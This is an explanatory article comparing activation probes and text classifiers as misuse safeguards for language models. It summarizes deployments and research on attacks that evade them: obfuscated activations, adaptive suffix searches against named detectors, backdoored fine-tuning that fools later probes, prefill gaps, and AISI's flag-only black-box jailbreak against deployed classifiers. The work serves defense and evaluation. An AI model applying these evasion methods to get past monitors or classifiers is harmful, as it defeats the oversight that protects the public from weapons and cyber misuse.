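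The probe's errors may differ because activations contain information that the text doesn't. That explanation would matter most to the case for white-box access. But the probe also used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third of its size. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from Sonnet 4's better understanding of the conversation, which a text classifier built from Sonnet 4 would share. Cunningham and colleagues didn't report a comparison that would separate the two explanations.

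Either way, the developer benefits because it is already paying to run the large model. Kramár and colleagues point out that monitoring every conversation with a text classifier as capable as the model itself could double the cost.

Their own tests also show that the probe and the text classifier have different weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, wrongly flagged 14% of legitimate cybersecurity questions, while their chosen probe flagged 7%. On attacks that became malicious gradually over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%.

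### Google's problem with long prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, in which a short harmful request can be hard to detect among ordinary code. Kramár and colleagues wanted to train their probes only on short prompts. Activations for long prompts didn't fit in their chips' memory, and working around this made training 22 times as expensive.

An attention probe should cope with long prompts better than a plain average does. It gives each token a value v, for how harmful it looks, and an importance s, and computes

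score = Σ(e^s × v) / Σ(e^s)

The developer can keep both sums as running totals, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Suppose a single incriminating token has an importance of 5 and all the others have 0. In a 100-token prompt, that token has a weight of 148 (e^5) out of a total of 247, so it supplies 60% of the score. In a 900,000-token prompt, it supplies less than 0.02%. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

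Kramár and colleagues tried taking the highest value anywhere in the prompt, a design they call MultiMax. A longer prompt can't dilute the maximum, but it gives harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. They selected a design that computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
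|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

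The selected probe did nearly as well on long prompts as the one whose training took more compute. No design was best at everything, and a single column of results can mislead. For example, the linear probe with the highest running average missed few attacks of either kind but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

The team also searched through about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. The search produced a design similar to MultiMax, although the system had been given no information about MultiMax. Its best design performed about as well as the selected probe.

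Anthropic's probe also uses a running average, but it reads every layer, which Kramár and colleagues did not test. Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations in their fixed test at 20,000 tokens. So it's unclear from the two papers whether Anthropic's probe would struggle with million-token prompts.

### Combining the Gemini probe with a language model

Like Anthropic, Kramár and colleagues use a language model as a second check, but they rely more on the probe. Their system lets a request through if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. It sends only the requests with scores in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

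Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error rate than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Error was lowest when about 8% of requests went to Flash. Sending more raised the error, because Flash's answers then replaced the probe's on requests that the probe had classified more accurately. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than for better accuracy.

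The error rate also depends on how the researchers weighted mistakes. They counted a false alarm on a legitimate security question as 1/25 as bad as one on an ordinary request. This makes sense for a company with mostly ordinary users, but security professionals might disagree.

Kramár and colleagues say they did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and that recent work suggests doing so may be impossible. All but one of the detectors in their main comparison also missed at least 14% of the requests that another language model had rewritten as stories in a single try. The exception, a version of MultiMax, missed 4% but wrongly flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The benefits they demonstrate are low cost and better handling of long prompts, against people who aren't specifically trying to beat the probe.

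### Probes in products in 2026

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google's deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini to detect attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks. Their published figures come from test datasets, not from the deployed system.

OpenAI also uses probes to detect cyber abuse. It added these activation classifiers when it released GPT-5.6 and built on that system for GPT-6 Astra, according to its September 1 post *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra is the first model OpenAI rates as having critical cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

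The classifiers work alongside refusal training, later review of conversations and action against abusive accounts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the gain to new training of the model and gives no separate figure for the activation classifiers. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it would like.

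Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives the fullest recent account. To prevent cyber misuse, a probe screens all traffic and sends what it flags to a text classifier, and the two together decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic repeatedly added attacks by its own automated attackers to the training data, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own. For chemical and biological weapons, the card lists "real-time classifier guards" among the protections but does not specify there whether they read activations.

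Anthropic hired outside testers to attack an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 with its safeguards on. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful tasks, using a prompt tailored to that task. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task without success. These campaigns were short compared with the 1,736 hours in the January paper. They also tested all the safeguards together, so they can't show how much the probe contributed.

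Anthropic also had to decide how much legitimate security work to block. Opus 5 lets users look for flaws in source code because this is a normal part of writing secure software, although Anthropic's earlier Fable 5 blocked much of it. Opus 5 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code and do more of this work. Some defenders do it too, and a more accurate probe wouldn't help them, because their requests can be identical to an attacker's. Security professionals can instead apply to Anthropic for an exemption, which depends on who the user is, not on the model's activations.

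## Can attackers hide from detectors that read activations?

Companies train their probes on activations from known harmful conversations. To get past a probe, an attacker needs the model to give a harmful answer while its activations look harmless to the probe. Researchers call these obfuscated activations. They can exist only if more than one pattern of activations can lead to a harmful answer. Otherwise, a probe that had learned the one pattern would catch every attack. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) easily found obfuscated activations in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, as they report in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*.

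### Searching for a harmful answer and a low score

The attack searches for an ending to add to a harmful request. It minimizes

unlikelihood of a harmful answer + λ × detector's score

where λ sets how much effort goes into fooling the detector. Metzen and colleagues had attacked their own image detector with a similar mixture.

Bailey and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of access. The stronger attacker has the weights and adds 16 input vectors that need not correspond to any words. One set of vectors works on many requests, including requests that weren't used to find it. The weaker attacker adds real text and sees only the detector's score and the model's next-token probabilities. This attacker has to run a separate search for every request, and the researchers tried it on 20 requests. They also looked for a single text ending that would work on all requests but did not find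 one.

The researchers tested two types of detector. They trained probes, some linear and others small networks with a hidden layer, on harmless conversations and plainly worded harmful ones. They also tested outlier detectors, which are fitted only to harmless activations and flag anything unusual. One of these used the Mahalanobis distance, as Lee and colleagues' image detector did. Each detector read activations from either the last token of the prompt or all the tokens of the answer, and most averaged their scores over many layers. The researchers set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, then measured recall, the share of harmful conversations it caught.

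When the search did not include the detector's score, the trained linear probes and small networks caught over 90% of a typical type of jailbreak, although their training data contained no jailbreaks. This supports the hope that a detector can generalize to attacks it has never seen. But when the search included the detector's score, the stronger attacker could often cut a probe's recall from 100% to 0% while still getting harmful answers 90% of the time. In one demonstration, the researchers controlled the detector's score at every layer and token so that a chart of the scores displayed a working QR code while the model wrote a harmful answer. Text endings lowered the recall of every probe, but not always to zero, and jailbroke the model less reliably.

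Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) kept their main result in the version published at ICLR, but that version is more encouraging to defenders. In 2024 they called obfuscation "a fundamental challenge to latent-space defenses". In 2026 they described their results as nuanced, reported that some probe designs were more robust than others, and suggested ways to reduce the weakness without removing it. An unsigned online summary of *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* says the most robust design was a small network that reads the tokens of the answer, and that it held up better only against attacks that append text. The summary is a weak source, but the 2024 version also found that detectors reading the answer worked best on ordinary jailbreaks.

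### Fooling detectors the attacker did not target

An attack on one detector often worked on others. Endings that fooled a trained linear probe also fooled a small network, and endings that fooled probes on the answer also fooled probes on the prompt, though not the reverse. Endings that fooled a probe did not fool an outlier detector, but endings that fooled one outlier detector, the Mahalanobis detector, also fooled probes on the prompt. Bailey and colleagues suggest that to fool an outlier detector, the attacker has to move the activations in among the harmless ones, where a probe will also pass them. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a developer uses could therefore target an outlier detector and hope to fool probes too.

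Their experiments on circuit breakers help show whether a successful attack reaches the harmful answer through different activations. Using the weights, they found one set of input vectors that got harmful answers to 95% of test requests from the Llama model with circuit breakers. They attributed this to aiming for a long harmful answer, where earlier attackers had aimed for a short phrase of agreement. The search ignored detectors, yet the resulting activations looked harmless to many of them. Probes that read the answer still caught the attack, but gave it much lower scores than plain harmful text. So the attack probably succeeded by finding activations that the circuit breakers' rerouting had not covered. When the search also targeted the detectors, it evaded all of them and still got harmful answers more than 75% of the time. A model with latent adversarial training showed similar trends.

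### Retraining the detector, then the model

Bailey and colleagues tested whether a developer could eventually catch all obfuscated activations by collecting them and retraining the detector. In each round, an attacker who had the weights searched for vectors that jailbroke the model and fooled the current probe. The defender then retrained the probe on the activations from that round and every earlier one. The probe always learned to catch all the previous attacks, but after 70 rounds the attacker could still find a new one, which suggests that obfuscated activations are not rare.

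The defenders used two designs, a small network and a group of linear probes. Against the linear probes, the share of requests that got harmful answers varied a lot and averaged about 50% late in the experiment, possibly because some searches failed by chance. Bailey and colleagues could not rule out that the attacker would run out of new activations after many more rounds. All the probes in this experiment read only the prompt. Other tests had shown that such probes are easier to fool, so a probe that reads the whole answer might do better.

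They then kept the probe fixed and retrained the model so that the probe would still detect harmful requests under attack. This method, Obfuscated Adversarial Training, is like latent adversarial training but aims to make the model easier to monitor. Against the original model, an attacker with the weights needed about ten minutes on one GPU to cut the probe's recall to zero and get harmful answers to 95% of requests. Against the retrained model, recall still fell to zero, but the search took about ten hours and the share of harmful answers fell to 35%. The attack became much harder, though a determined attacker could still easily run one GPU for ten hours. *Training Against the Monitor*, a post on LessWrong, applied the method to two smaller Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion weights. Stronger attacks could still suppress the signal while the harmful behavior remained, though this result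 comes from only one trained model of each size.

Attackers can also interfere before the detector exists. In another experiment, Bailey and colleagues let the attacker fine-tune the model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared, while keeping its activations inconspicuous. The defender then trained new detectors on the fine-tuned model, and the attack fooled every type of detector the attacker had prepared for, and some others. A company that builds its product on someone else's open-weight model could face this attack.

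Attackers who can only slip examples into a developer's training data have much less control, but they sometimes succeeded too. In one test, around 200 planted examples with a simple trigger phrase made the model misbehave on more than half of inputs with the trigger and under 0.5% of those without it, and none of the outlier detectors was reliable. However, the misbehavior was only printing a hostile sentence, and the attacker would also have to guess details of the developer's training process.

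### Why there is room to hide

A linear probe measures an activation along one direction. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the activation can change along 4,095 perpendicular directions without affecting the probe's score. The model's later layers use many of those directions, so two activations can lead to the same answer while only one triggers the probe.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the later layers write harmful instructions whenever the first and third add up to more than 4. Ordinary harmful requests produce activations like (5, 1, 0), so a developer trains a probe that flags any activation whose first number is above 2. An attacker who finds an input that produces (1, 1, 4) gets the same instructions, because 1 + 4 = 5, but the probe doesn't flag it. Zou and colleagues claim that a harmful answer has the same representation whichever attack elicits it. That would be true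 of this model if "representation" meant the sum of the first and third numbers. But the developer's training examples all had a large first number, so the probe could not have learned from them to check the third.

Attackers can hide from these detectors only to a point, because many activation patterns can produce the same output, though not every pattern can. Bailey and colleagues tried to find input vectors that made a model's activations almost perpendicular to their usual values while leaving its answers to ordinary conversations unchanged, and failed.

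Attackers can also exploit the choice of which layers and tokens a detector reads. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a defense that skips layers where a jailbreak seems to have the most influence. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts largely intact, but according to the paper, an attack could evade it by spreading its influence over many layers. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* compared five defenses on seven models with 7 to 31 billion weights, and found that defenses that read only the prompt are "structurally blind" to prefill attacks, which begin after the detector has finished reading.

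### HiddenDetect and its rivals

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (June 2026) attacked four published detectors on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion weights. One of the detectors, HiddenDetect, builds a refusal vector from words such as "sorry" and flags a prompt if its activations in certain layers match this vector too closely. Each attack used the model's weights and full knowledge of the detector to search for a string of text, with an extra term in the search objective for evading that detector.

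The table shows the share of attack prompts that each detector caught, with thresholds set to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. MTK is Zhang and colleagues' own detector.

| Detector | What it examines | Standard attack, Llama 2 | Adaptive attack, Llama 2 | Adaptive attack, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Last prompt token, selected layers | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | Activations at one layer | 73% | 0% | 0% |
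| GradSafe | Gradients | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | Last few prompt tokens, final layer | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | Nearest neighbors at every layer | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The adaptive attack on HiddenDetect got harmful answers to 81% of requests on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. Counting only attacks that also evaded the detector, the estimated success rates were 78% and 90%. For MTK, they were only 17% and 13%. Zhang and colleagues calculated these estimates by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of prompts the detector missed. This assumes that the detector misses successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

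MTK compares a prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks the references by how close their activations are to the prompt's and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. If the 12 closest references are all harmful, for example, the nearest harmless one has rank 13. For a harmless prompt, these ranks should be low at every layer. Zhang and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts tended to be close to harmful references in the middle layers and to move toward harmless ones in later layers. An outlier detector trained on harmless prompts flags unusual sequences of ranks.

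### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield, a detector from an earlier paper, flags a prompt only if its signals for toxic content and for jailbreaking are both above their thresholds. That paper reported that attacks adapted to JBShield never succeeded, but it did not describe them in detail. *Revisiting JBShield* therefore tested the detector again on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, giving the attacker the weights and full knowledge of the detector.

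A search that only suppressed the refusal direction succeeded on at most 6.1% of prompts, because JBShield flagged nearly everything it produced. Adding a term that lowered the toxic signal raised the success rate to 46.2% on average and 53.4% in the best setting. These percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate. The best setting produced candidates for 88 of 100 requests, so it succeeded on about 47 of the 100. The attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time against the version of JBShield that also edits activations.

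The jailbreak signal stayed above its threshold for every prompt the final attack produced, so a rule that flagged a prompt on either signal would have caught them all. This doesn't show that the stricter rule is robust, because the attack had no reason to lower the jailbreak signal. In a separate test, an attack aimed only at the jailbreak signal lowered it within a few steps but produced no harmful answers.

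The paper proposes a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). RTV measures how closely a prompt's activations point along the refusal direction in several layers and at several tokens, producing 15 numbers. It then uses the Mahalanobis distance to check whether the combination is normal for either a harmless or a plainly harmful prompt. The median distance was 2.7 for both kinds and 7.1 for the prompts that had beaten JBShield. RTV doesn't need to flag plainly harmful prompts because it relies on the model to refuse them.

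To get past RTV, an attacker has to weaken the refusal direction enough for the model to comply while keeping all 15 numbers normal. The best attack with full knowledge of RTV succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. If that 13-fold increase is relative to the attack on JBShield, each success takes about 86 times as much computation (13 × 46.2 / 7). Unlike the JBShield result, this is evidence that a detector's design can make evasion computationally demanding.

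### Have outsiders tested the replacements?

The only published adaptive attacks on MTK and RTV so far appear to be by their own designers. JBShield's designers also reported success against adaptive attacks, but others later broke it. The designers of the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had reported similar success. A detector's designers have less reason than outsiders to spend months trying to break it.

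Caution is also warranted because MTK's ranks come from sorting, which has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues had to attack a smoother substitute. Athalye and colleagues found that when defenses for image classifiers lacked useful gradients, failed attacks reflected weaknesses in the attack more than strength in the defense. An attacker might do better against MTK with a different substitute or with a search that needs no gradient, like the one Bailey and colleagues used for text.

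The 7% figure for RTV comes from one model. *Revisiting JBShield* does not claim that 15 numbers are harder to fake than one, and notes that Bailey and colleagues fooled Mahalanobis detectors that read thousands of numbers. It attributes any robustness to the difficulty of suppressing refusal while keeping the activations normal. An attacker therefore needs to make the model comply without disturbing the refusal signal in the prompt's activations, which a prefill attack does. RTV and MTK both have this gap because they read only the prompt. A developer could close it by having the detector read the answer as well.

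### What makes hiding expensive

In the earlier model with three numbers, the attacker needs the first and third to add up to more than 4. If the developer adds a second probe that flags any activation whose third number is above 3, the attacker can still use (2, 1, 2.5), whose first and third numbers add up to 4.5, without triggering either probe. If the second probe's threshold is 2 instead, the sum can't exceed 4 without triggering a probe. The lower threshold will also flag more harmless text, so it is practical only if harmless activations rarely have a third number above 2. Nobody knows how many probes a real model would need.

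Adding more probes of the same type has not been enough to stop attackers. In one of Bailey and colleagues' tests, an attacker who knew the weights of an image classifier fooled most of 52 probes, one for each block of the network, by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Bailey and colleagues also fooled harmfulness detectors in Llama 3, most of which averaged over many layers.

Evading detectors on more layers can make the model's answers worse, though. Bailey and colleagues showed this with SQL database queries, which they could run to check the results. They trained detectors to recognize SQL in the activations of a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and 26 layers. An attacker with the weights could fool the detectors on all the layers while the model went on writing SQL, but the more layers the attack had to evade, the less often the queries returned the right data. This decline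 occurred with all four types of detector and was slightly steeper for those using sparse autoencoders.

The ICLR version calls this loss the obfuscation tax. It could matter a great deal for dangerous requests, since a weapon recipe with a wrong step may be useless. But the experiment used a small model and one set of input vectors for all the queries, and an attacker who searched separately for each query might lose less. The harmfulness tests couldn't show whether dangerous answers suffer a similar loss, because the judge gave high scores to answers that were easy for the model to write.

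Adding a detector that works differently may help more than probing extra layers. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested a probe on one layer of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, using prompt injections. An attacker with the weights found a string of text that cut the probe's recall from 100% to 47.5%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The same string cut the recall of a separate classifier that read the text only from 62.5% to 60%. If the two detectors' misses were independent, about 21% of the attacks would get past both, compared with 52.5% for the probe alone. But the attacker wasn't trying to fool the text classifier, and one who knew about it could search for a string that fools both. The text classifier was also much worse than the probe before the attack, so a developer would be relying on the weaker detector once an attacker had fooled the probe.

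The unsigned summary recommends pairing a probe with an outlier detector. This would add little if the probe read only the prompt, because an attack on the Mahalanobis outlier detector also fooled such probes. A probe that reads the answer is a better choice, since attacks on that detector generally did not fool such probes. However, an attacker who trained a model against both types of detector at once evaded both.

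Checking the answer's text constrains the attacker differently, because the text is the one thing the attacker can't change freely. An input can change how the model represents a poison internally without changing a word of the instructions. To get past a classifier that reads the instructions, the attacker has to disguise the words, which made Claude much less accurate in Cunningham and colleagues' tests. Having to keep the activations inconspicuous as well may reduce accuracy further, but the published tests measured the two effects separately.

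## Does the advantage remain when attackers see only the model's answers?

Most of the attacks that evaded activation detectors required access to the model's weights, at least while the attacker was developing the attack. Users of a hosted model can only send it text and read its answers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than hosted ones. Hiding the weights can't explain the whole gap, because companies also protect their hosted models with classifiers. The testers eventually broke every system they tried.

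### What a hosted attacker lacks

An attacker with the weights can compute gradients, and even the weaker attacker in Bailey and colleagues' experiments saw the detector's score after every attempt. An attacker who sees only a hosted model's answers has no access to gradients or detector scores.

Suppose a detector blocks any conversation that scores above 0, and an attempt scores 6. The attacker changes a word and the score falls to 5.8. An attacker who can see the scores knows to keep the change, but one who sees only the model's answers gets two identical refusals and can't tell whether the change helped.

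Attackers who see only a hosted model's answers may also not know what kind of detector they face, or which of several detectors stopped them. For example, a refusal from Claude could come from the model's own training or from the classifiers.

But attackers still learn whether the system blocked each attempt, and sometimes they learn more. Anthropic's classifiers check an answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, so an interrupted answer shows roughly which part triggered the block. Researchers have known since at least 2018 that an attacker can fool an image classifier using only its final labels. Language-model classifiers seemed harder to attack this way, because nearly every attempt at a seriously harmful question gets the same refusal. Until 2026, the few publicly reported successes against Anthropic's classifiers had relied on people.

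### Universal jailbreaks from flagged-or-not feedback

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at AISI reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026) that they had automated the development of universal jailbreaks against deployed classifiers. The attack's only feedback was whether the system flagged each attempt. They attacked two companies' biological-misuse classifiers and scored each answer by how many specific technical details it contained. Without the attack, the score was 0% on both systems.

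| Classifier | Model it guarded | Date of version tested | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best of 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 27, 2025 | 660,000 | $330 | 68.0% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI's input classifier | GPT-5 | November 6–7, 2025 | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so a user would have done worse on a typical try. The Anthropic scores also relied on some extra prompting to draw out fuller answers, without which the average was 25.5%. Still, the attack worked on questions that the researchers hadn't used to develop it, and Anthropic confirmed that it would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in the company's bounty program. Human attackers had spent about 3,700 hours on an earlier version of the same classifiers and found one universal jailbreak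 in more than 300,000 conversations.

The $330 covers only the queries. Most of the expense was in developing the attack, which took AISI months. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a shorter account of the work, reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. Anthropic built its classifiers to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets, and Davies and colleagues withheld details that such people would need. The attack also depended on a jailbreak that a person found to get past the model's own refusals, though the researchers considered that the easy part.

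The attackers also had an advantage that ordinary customers lack, because the companies had agreed not to ban their accounts. Davies and colleagues expect that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. The result shows that the classifiers alone couldn't withstand this search, but not that someone could carry it out unnoticed.

### Did evading the classifier spoil the answers?

Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and measured how much accuracy the models lost on five sets of science questions (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, May 2026). Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

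AISI's attack harmed the models' answers least relative to how often it evaded the classifier. It got past the deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time on the three models that Anthropic protects this way (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), and each model lost less than 5% of its accuracy. Complicated ciphers evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. Zhu and colleagues also compared 135 attack strings from one run of AISI's method. Strings that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did no more harm to the model's answers, so in this case attackers could keep optimizing without making the answers worse.

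The evasion figures come from only 25 harmful prompts, so 23 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 99%. The researchers also counted an evasion whenever the classifier didn't block an exchange, and they don't describe checking whether the model had given a harmful answer. A polite refusal would probably pass the classifier and so count as an evasion.

The accuracy figures come from harmless questions, on the assumption that the loss would be similar on harmful ones. They may not hold for longer projects. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, and AISI's attack reduced it much more than it had on single questions. The researchers attributed this to how they had adapted the attack, and an attacker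 could adapt it better. They advised developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, and the results support that advice, at least for questions the model can answer in one reply.

### Did either test face a probe?

The February test almost certainly did not attack the probe system. AISI attacked the classifiers that were guarding Sonnet 4.5 on November 27, 2025, and Anthropic began its shadow deployment of the probe system on that model on December 1. The probe system blocked nothing during the shadow deployment, so it could not have produced the refusals that AISI's attack relied on.

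The May test is harder to interpret because Anthropic could have been using a probe for biology by then, or still relying on text classifiers alone. Zhu and colleagues say they used the latest deployed classifier, which they also call an exchange classifier, and they never mention probes. Cunningham and colleagues mostly use "exchange classifier" for a separate language model that reads the prompt and answer together, but some of their figure captions apply it to probes as well. They also wrote in January that the probe system "is used to guard" Sonnet 4.5, though the only use on real traffic they describe is the shadow deployment. Anthropic referred to the same month simply as "deployment".

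The published account doesn't settle whether Zhu and colleagues used text classifiers or probes, but one detail weakly suggests text classifiers. They first generated an answer and then scored the finished exchange, which is simple with a classifier that reads text. A probe would have needed the activations of whichever model wrote the answer, and they don't mention collecting any.

So it is still unknown whether an attacker who sees only refusals can beat a system that includes a probe, or how many queries that would take. If the May test included a probe, it is the best evidence so far that internal access gives hosted models little protection against a skilled attacker. Otherwise, both studies are about classifiers that read text, and neither answers the question.

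After reproducing AISI's attack, Anthropic told the institute that probes "may be more resistant" to it than text classifiers, possibly because attack strings that work on probes are harder to find. Davies and colleagues list this as a preliminary finding and give no numbers.

A probe's advantage over a separate classifier could plausibly remain when attackers see only the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the attack text misleads the classifier while the guarded model ignores it and answers normally, which is possible because they are two different models reading the same text. A probe reads the activations of the model that answers, so text which that model ignores should barely change the probe's score. The attacker would need text that changes the activations enough to fool the probe without spoiling the answer. Bailey and colleagues found input vectors that did this, but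 they had the weights of a much smaller model. Nobody has published an attempt to do it using only refusals as feedback.

### How much should a developer rely on secrecy?

Anthropic partly follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Cunningham and colleagues published the design of the probe system but kept the probe's learned weights private. In a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic listed which cyber harms its classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. But in a February 2026 risk report, it removed a section on safeguards and several other passages, citing public safety.

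If a classifier's learned weights are its secret key, they are a weak one. Someone guessing a 128-bit encryption key can't tell how close a wrong guess was, so finding the key takes about 10³⁸ guesses on average. A classifier usually treats similar texts alike, so an attacker can learn something about the next verdict from the last one. AISI's attack needed 660,000 queries and did not recover any weights. Even if a developer kept every detail of a classifier secret, the classifier would still have to refuse harmful requests, and each refusal would reveal a little about how it works.

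Attacks take longer when the developer withholds gradients and scores. Bailey and colleagues, who had the weights of a small open model, fooled a probe in about ten minutes on one GPU, while AISI, without such access, needed months of development and hundreds of thousands of queries. The two teams attacked different systems, so we can't calculate the exact benefit from these figures. Withholding this information also gives the developer a record of the attempts.

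A developer can also replace its classifier, which helps only if attacks on the old one fail on the new one. Anthropic says that it has changed its classifiers repeatedly and that it generally runs a new bounty program before deploying a significant change. Another of its preliminary findings is that randomly using one of two similarly trained classifiers may improve robustness, even though each is vulnerable alone. If an attack always gets past one classifier but gets past the other only 20% of the time, choosing between them at random will block 40% of the attacker's queries, or about 12 in a conversation of 30. Davies and colleagues did not test their attack on classifiers with much randomness.

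Secrecy harms outsiders, who can't check Anthropic's claims. If the company had disclosed what input its classifier used in May 2026, an attacker would have gained very little, and other researchers would know whether the probe had failed.

### Watching accounts as well as messages

Davies and colleagues concluded that defenders can't rely on judging each conversation separately and should add batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries. For this, the developer only needs to run the model and be able to log the queries, so white-box access isn't required.

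The developer has an advantage while an attacker is still searching, because the search is likely to trigger far more flags than ordinary use. Anthropic's probe system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so a typical user who sends 660 queries will see about 0.3 refusals. AISI sent 660,000 queries and reported only that many were flagged. If an attacker spread that many queries over 1,000 accounts and the system flagged one in ten, each account would send 660 queries and collect 66 flags. With 10,000 accounts, each would collect about 7 flags from 66 queries, while an ordinary user sending 66 queries would average 0.03 refusals.

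Counting flags by account also makes false alarms easier to recognize, because several flags from one new account are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag. However, some users trigger more false alarms than others. A virologist may set off a biology classifier every day, so a developer who banned accounts automatically would lose some of the customers with the best reasons to ask about biology.

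Attackers produce far fewer flagged queries once they have a working jailbreak. Anthropic considers the most likely threat to be someone who uses an effective jailbreak that is already public, and expects a person without expertise to need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. That person leaves no record of searching for a jailbreak. If the jailbreak evades the classifier 92% of the time, 50 queries will produce four flags on average, and the chance of producing none is under 2%. If it always evades the classifier, there will be no flags.

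The developer would then have to find the conversations some other way. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic planned to run more powerful classifiers on past conversations to identify jailbreaks. In February 2026, the same month that UK AISI called for more monitoring, Anthropic said it had given this lower priority because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. This doesn't directly conflict with AISI's recommendation, because rereading old conversations is different from looking for bursts of flags. But Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can have the records and still find them hard to act on. AISI says that Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed defenses against its attack, but doesn't describe them.

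Anthropic lets vetted users work without the classifiers, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. Someone who stole one of those users' access keys would not need to jailbreak the classifiers, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch criminal markets for leaked keys.

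## What follows from the model being both the attacker's tool and the target?

A language model contains the knowledge its developer wants to keep from attackers, whereas an antivirus program doesn't contain the viruses it looks for. Refusal training, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training change how the model answers but leave most of that knowledge in its weights. An attacker doesn't need to know anything about poisons if they have a jailbreak, which is text that makes the model output what it has learned.

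The text used in the attack also produces the developer's evidence of it. The model computes its activations from the conversation, much of which the attacker wrote. The attacker can therefore change a probe's readings by changing the words, though only as far as the model's weights allow.

### One network or two

A developer can monitor a model by putting a probe on its activations or by running a separate classifier on the text. The model computes activations f(x) from the text x, and both its answer and the probe's score depend on f(x). The classifier computes its score, c(x), from x without using f(x).

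To get past the probe, an attacker needs text whose activations f(x) lead to a harmful answer and score low on the probe. If no activations do both, no wording will work. A separate classifier can be bypassed with text that the model interprets correctly and the classifier misinterprets, and such text can exist even if the model has only one way of representing harm. Using a probe therefore prevents the attacker from exploiting differences in how the model and a classifier interpret text. But Bailey and colleagues found many activations in Llama 3 that both led to harmful answers and scored low, so attackers may not need such differences.

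A probe that shares the model's computation helps most when the model has to decode the request. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and told the model to put them together. A classifier that read only the prompt could mistake this for ordinary code. The attacks often became easier to detect once the model began to answer, because it tended to write out the reassembled question. A probe might not need to wait for the answer, since the model has to work out the question first. A separate classifier has to work out the question itself, and developers usually make it much smaller than the model it guards to save money.

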